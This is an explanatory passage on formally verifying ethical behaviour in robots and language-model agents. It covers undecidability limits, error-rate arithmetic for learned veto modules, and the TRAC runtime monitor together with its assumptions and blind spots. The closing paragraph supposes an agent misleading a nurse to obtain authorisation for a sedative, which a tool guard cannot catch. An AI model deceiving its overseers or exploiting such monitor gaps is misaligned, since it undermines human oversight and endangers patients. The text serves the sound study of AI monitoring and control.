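One of the failed properties requires COMPAS to assess people without using sensitive attributes. With these labels, its condition becomes "everyone who is not African-American reoffended". Real records will violate that whether or not COMPAS uses race. The pass on appeals is equally uninformative, since it depends on risk categories. COMPAS may well be unfair, but these results are not evidence of it, because the solver worked correctly on input that was already wrong.

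### Why no program can check every machine

A standard argument from computer science shows that no program can determine from a robot's code, for every possible robot, whether it will ever act wrongly.

Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a robot will ever deceive a patient. For any program P, we could build a robot that runs P and then, if P finishes, hides medicine in the patient's food. This robot deceives the patient if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program finishes.

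Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that applies H to D's own code and then does the opposite. D would run forever if H predicted that it finishes, and stop if H predicted that it runs forever, so H would be wrong either way. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or all lack. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* uses Turing's result in a trolley case where a device cannot recognise the better of two choices.

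The argument doesn't apply to finite models because it requires a robot that can run any program P, and some programs need unlimited memory. A system with N states must repeat a state within N steps, so a checker can list everything that can happen and stop. The grid has at most 25³, or 15,625, arrangements of the robot and the two humans.

Every real computer also has finite memory, so in principle the argument does not apply to actual robots. This helps little in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, far more than any checker could visit. Bremner and colleagues already had trouble with three tasks.

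The result also does not rule out a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and it does not stop designers from building only machines that a checker can handle. A veto module avoids the problem in another way, because it only has to determine whether the current suggestion is deceptive, not whether the proposer will ever suggest deceiving the patient.

For trained systems, researchers usually check a smaller abstraction. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents one algorithm that checks whether a learning agent has the right obligations and another that changes its policy until the agent meets them, and demonstrates both on simplified models of neural policies and on toy grid worlds. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith) builds an abstraction from obligatory, permissible and forbidden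 actions and checks a prototype. In both cases, the proof applies to the real agent only as far as the abstraction matches it.

### The odds for a learned veto module

When the veto module is itself a neural network, the best available evidence is usually an error rate. Suppose that 2% of the care robot's proposals violate a rule and that the module misses 1% of those. The chance that any one decision lets a violation through is

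0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A module that catches 99% of violations still has an 18% chance of letting at least one through. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance is about 86%.

To bring the figure for 1,000 decisions down to 1%, the module could miss only about one violation in 2,000. To be 95% confident of such a rate, the developers would have to test the module on about 6,000 proposals that break the rule, and it would have to catch every one. If violations make up 2% of ordinary proposals, the developers would need to go through about 300,000 proposals to find that many.

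Real errors are seldom independent. If the module misses violations in batches of ten, perhaps because it misreads one patient's way of speaking, the chance of any violation in 1,000 decisions falls to about 2%. The expected number stays at 0.2, but when violations occur, all ten affect the same patient. An average error rate doesn't show this, so developers should also report errors by type of case.

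A proof about a hand-written veto module has no such error rate, as long as the module receives correct labels. If a neural network supplies the labels, the same arithmetic applies to the network's labelling.

### Agents built on language models

Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of a large language model with the techniques of 2026. They recommend proving properties of the parts around it, such as its tool calls, memory operations and the states a designer has defined for it.

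The most developed example is TRAC, a monitor designed for agents whose internals are inaccessible (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, 2026). A labeller reads each input and output and lists which statements are true, such as "the patient has consented". The monitor then rewrites each rule into what remains to be satisfied. For example, a rule might say that the agent must tell nobody about a missed dose until the patient consents. If neither happens in a step, the rule stays the same. If the patient consents, nothing remains to be satisfied. If the agent tells someone first, the rule becomes false and the monitor reports a violation, together with the steps that led to it.

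Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound. If it reports a violation, no continuation of the conversation could satisfy the rule, and if it reports that the rule is satisfied, no continuation could violate it. The proof assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes and misses nothing relevant.

The monitor can never reach a final verdict on a duty without a deadline. In the paper's example, an agent must eventually pay every valid invoice, and the monitor can only report that the rule is neither satisfied nor violated yet.

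The researchers tested TRAC on agents in a truck-delivery problem, a text-based cooking game and a simulated science lab. They compared it with a common alternative, in which a language model reads the whole log and judges whether the agent broke a rule. Small models that only labelled each step for the monitor did at least as well as leading models acting as judges. The judges became less accurate as more steps separated the relevant events and as the number of rules and statements grew. These results support using the language model to recognise events and the monitor to track their order.

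These environments suited the method because a program could read the correct labels directly from the state of the game, and the researchers used those labels to determine which violations had occurred. There is no such record of whether a sentence deceives a patient, so the results show how well the monitor handles sequences but show much less about how it would handle vague terms.

An extended version tries to prevent violations by sampling several possible continuations from the agent and estimating what share would break a rule. If the share is too high, it can draw a new response, add a reminder of the rule to the prompt or hand the step to a safer model. In experiments on particular agents, this greatly reduced violations and largely preserved performance on the task. The soundness theorem does not cover this reduction, because the estimate comes from a limited number of samples.

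The firmest guarantees for a language-model agent therefore concern actions that a computer can recognise without interpretation. The ban on giving a sedative before the nurse authorises it can qualify if the robot dispenses the drug by calling a particular tool and only the nurse's account can create an authorisation entry. A short program can then block every unauthorised call, and a model checker can verify that it does so however the language model behaves. But the program cannot detect whether the agent misled the nurse to get the authorisation.
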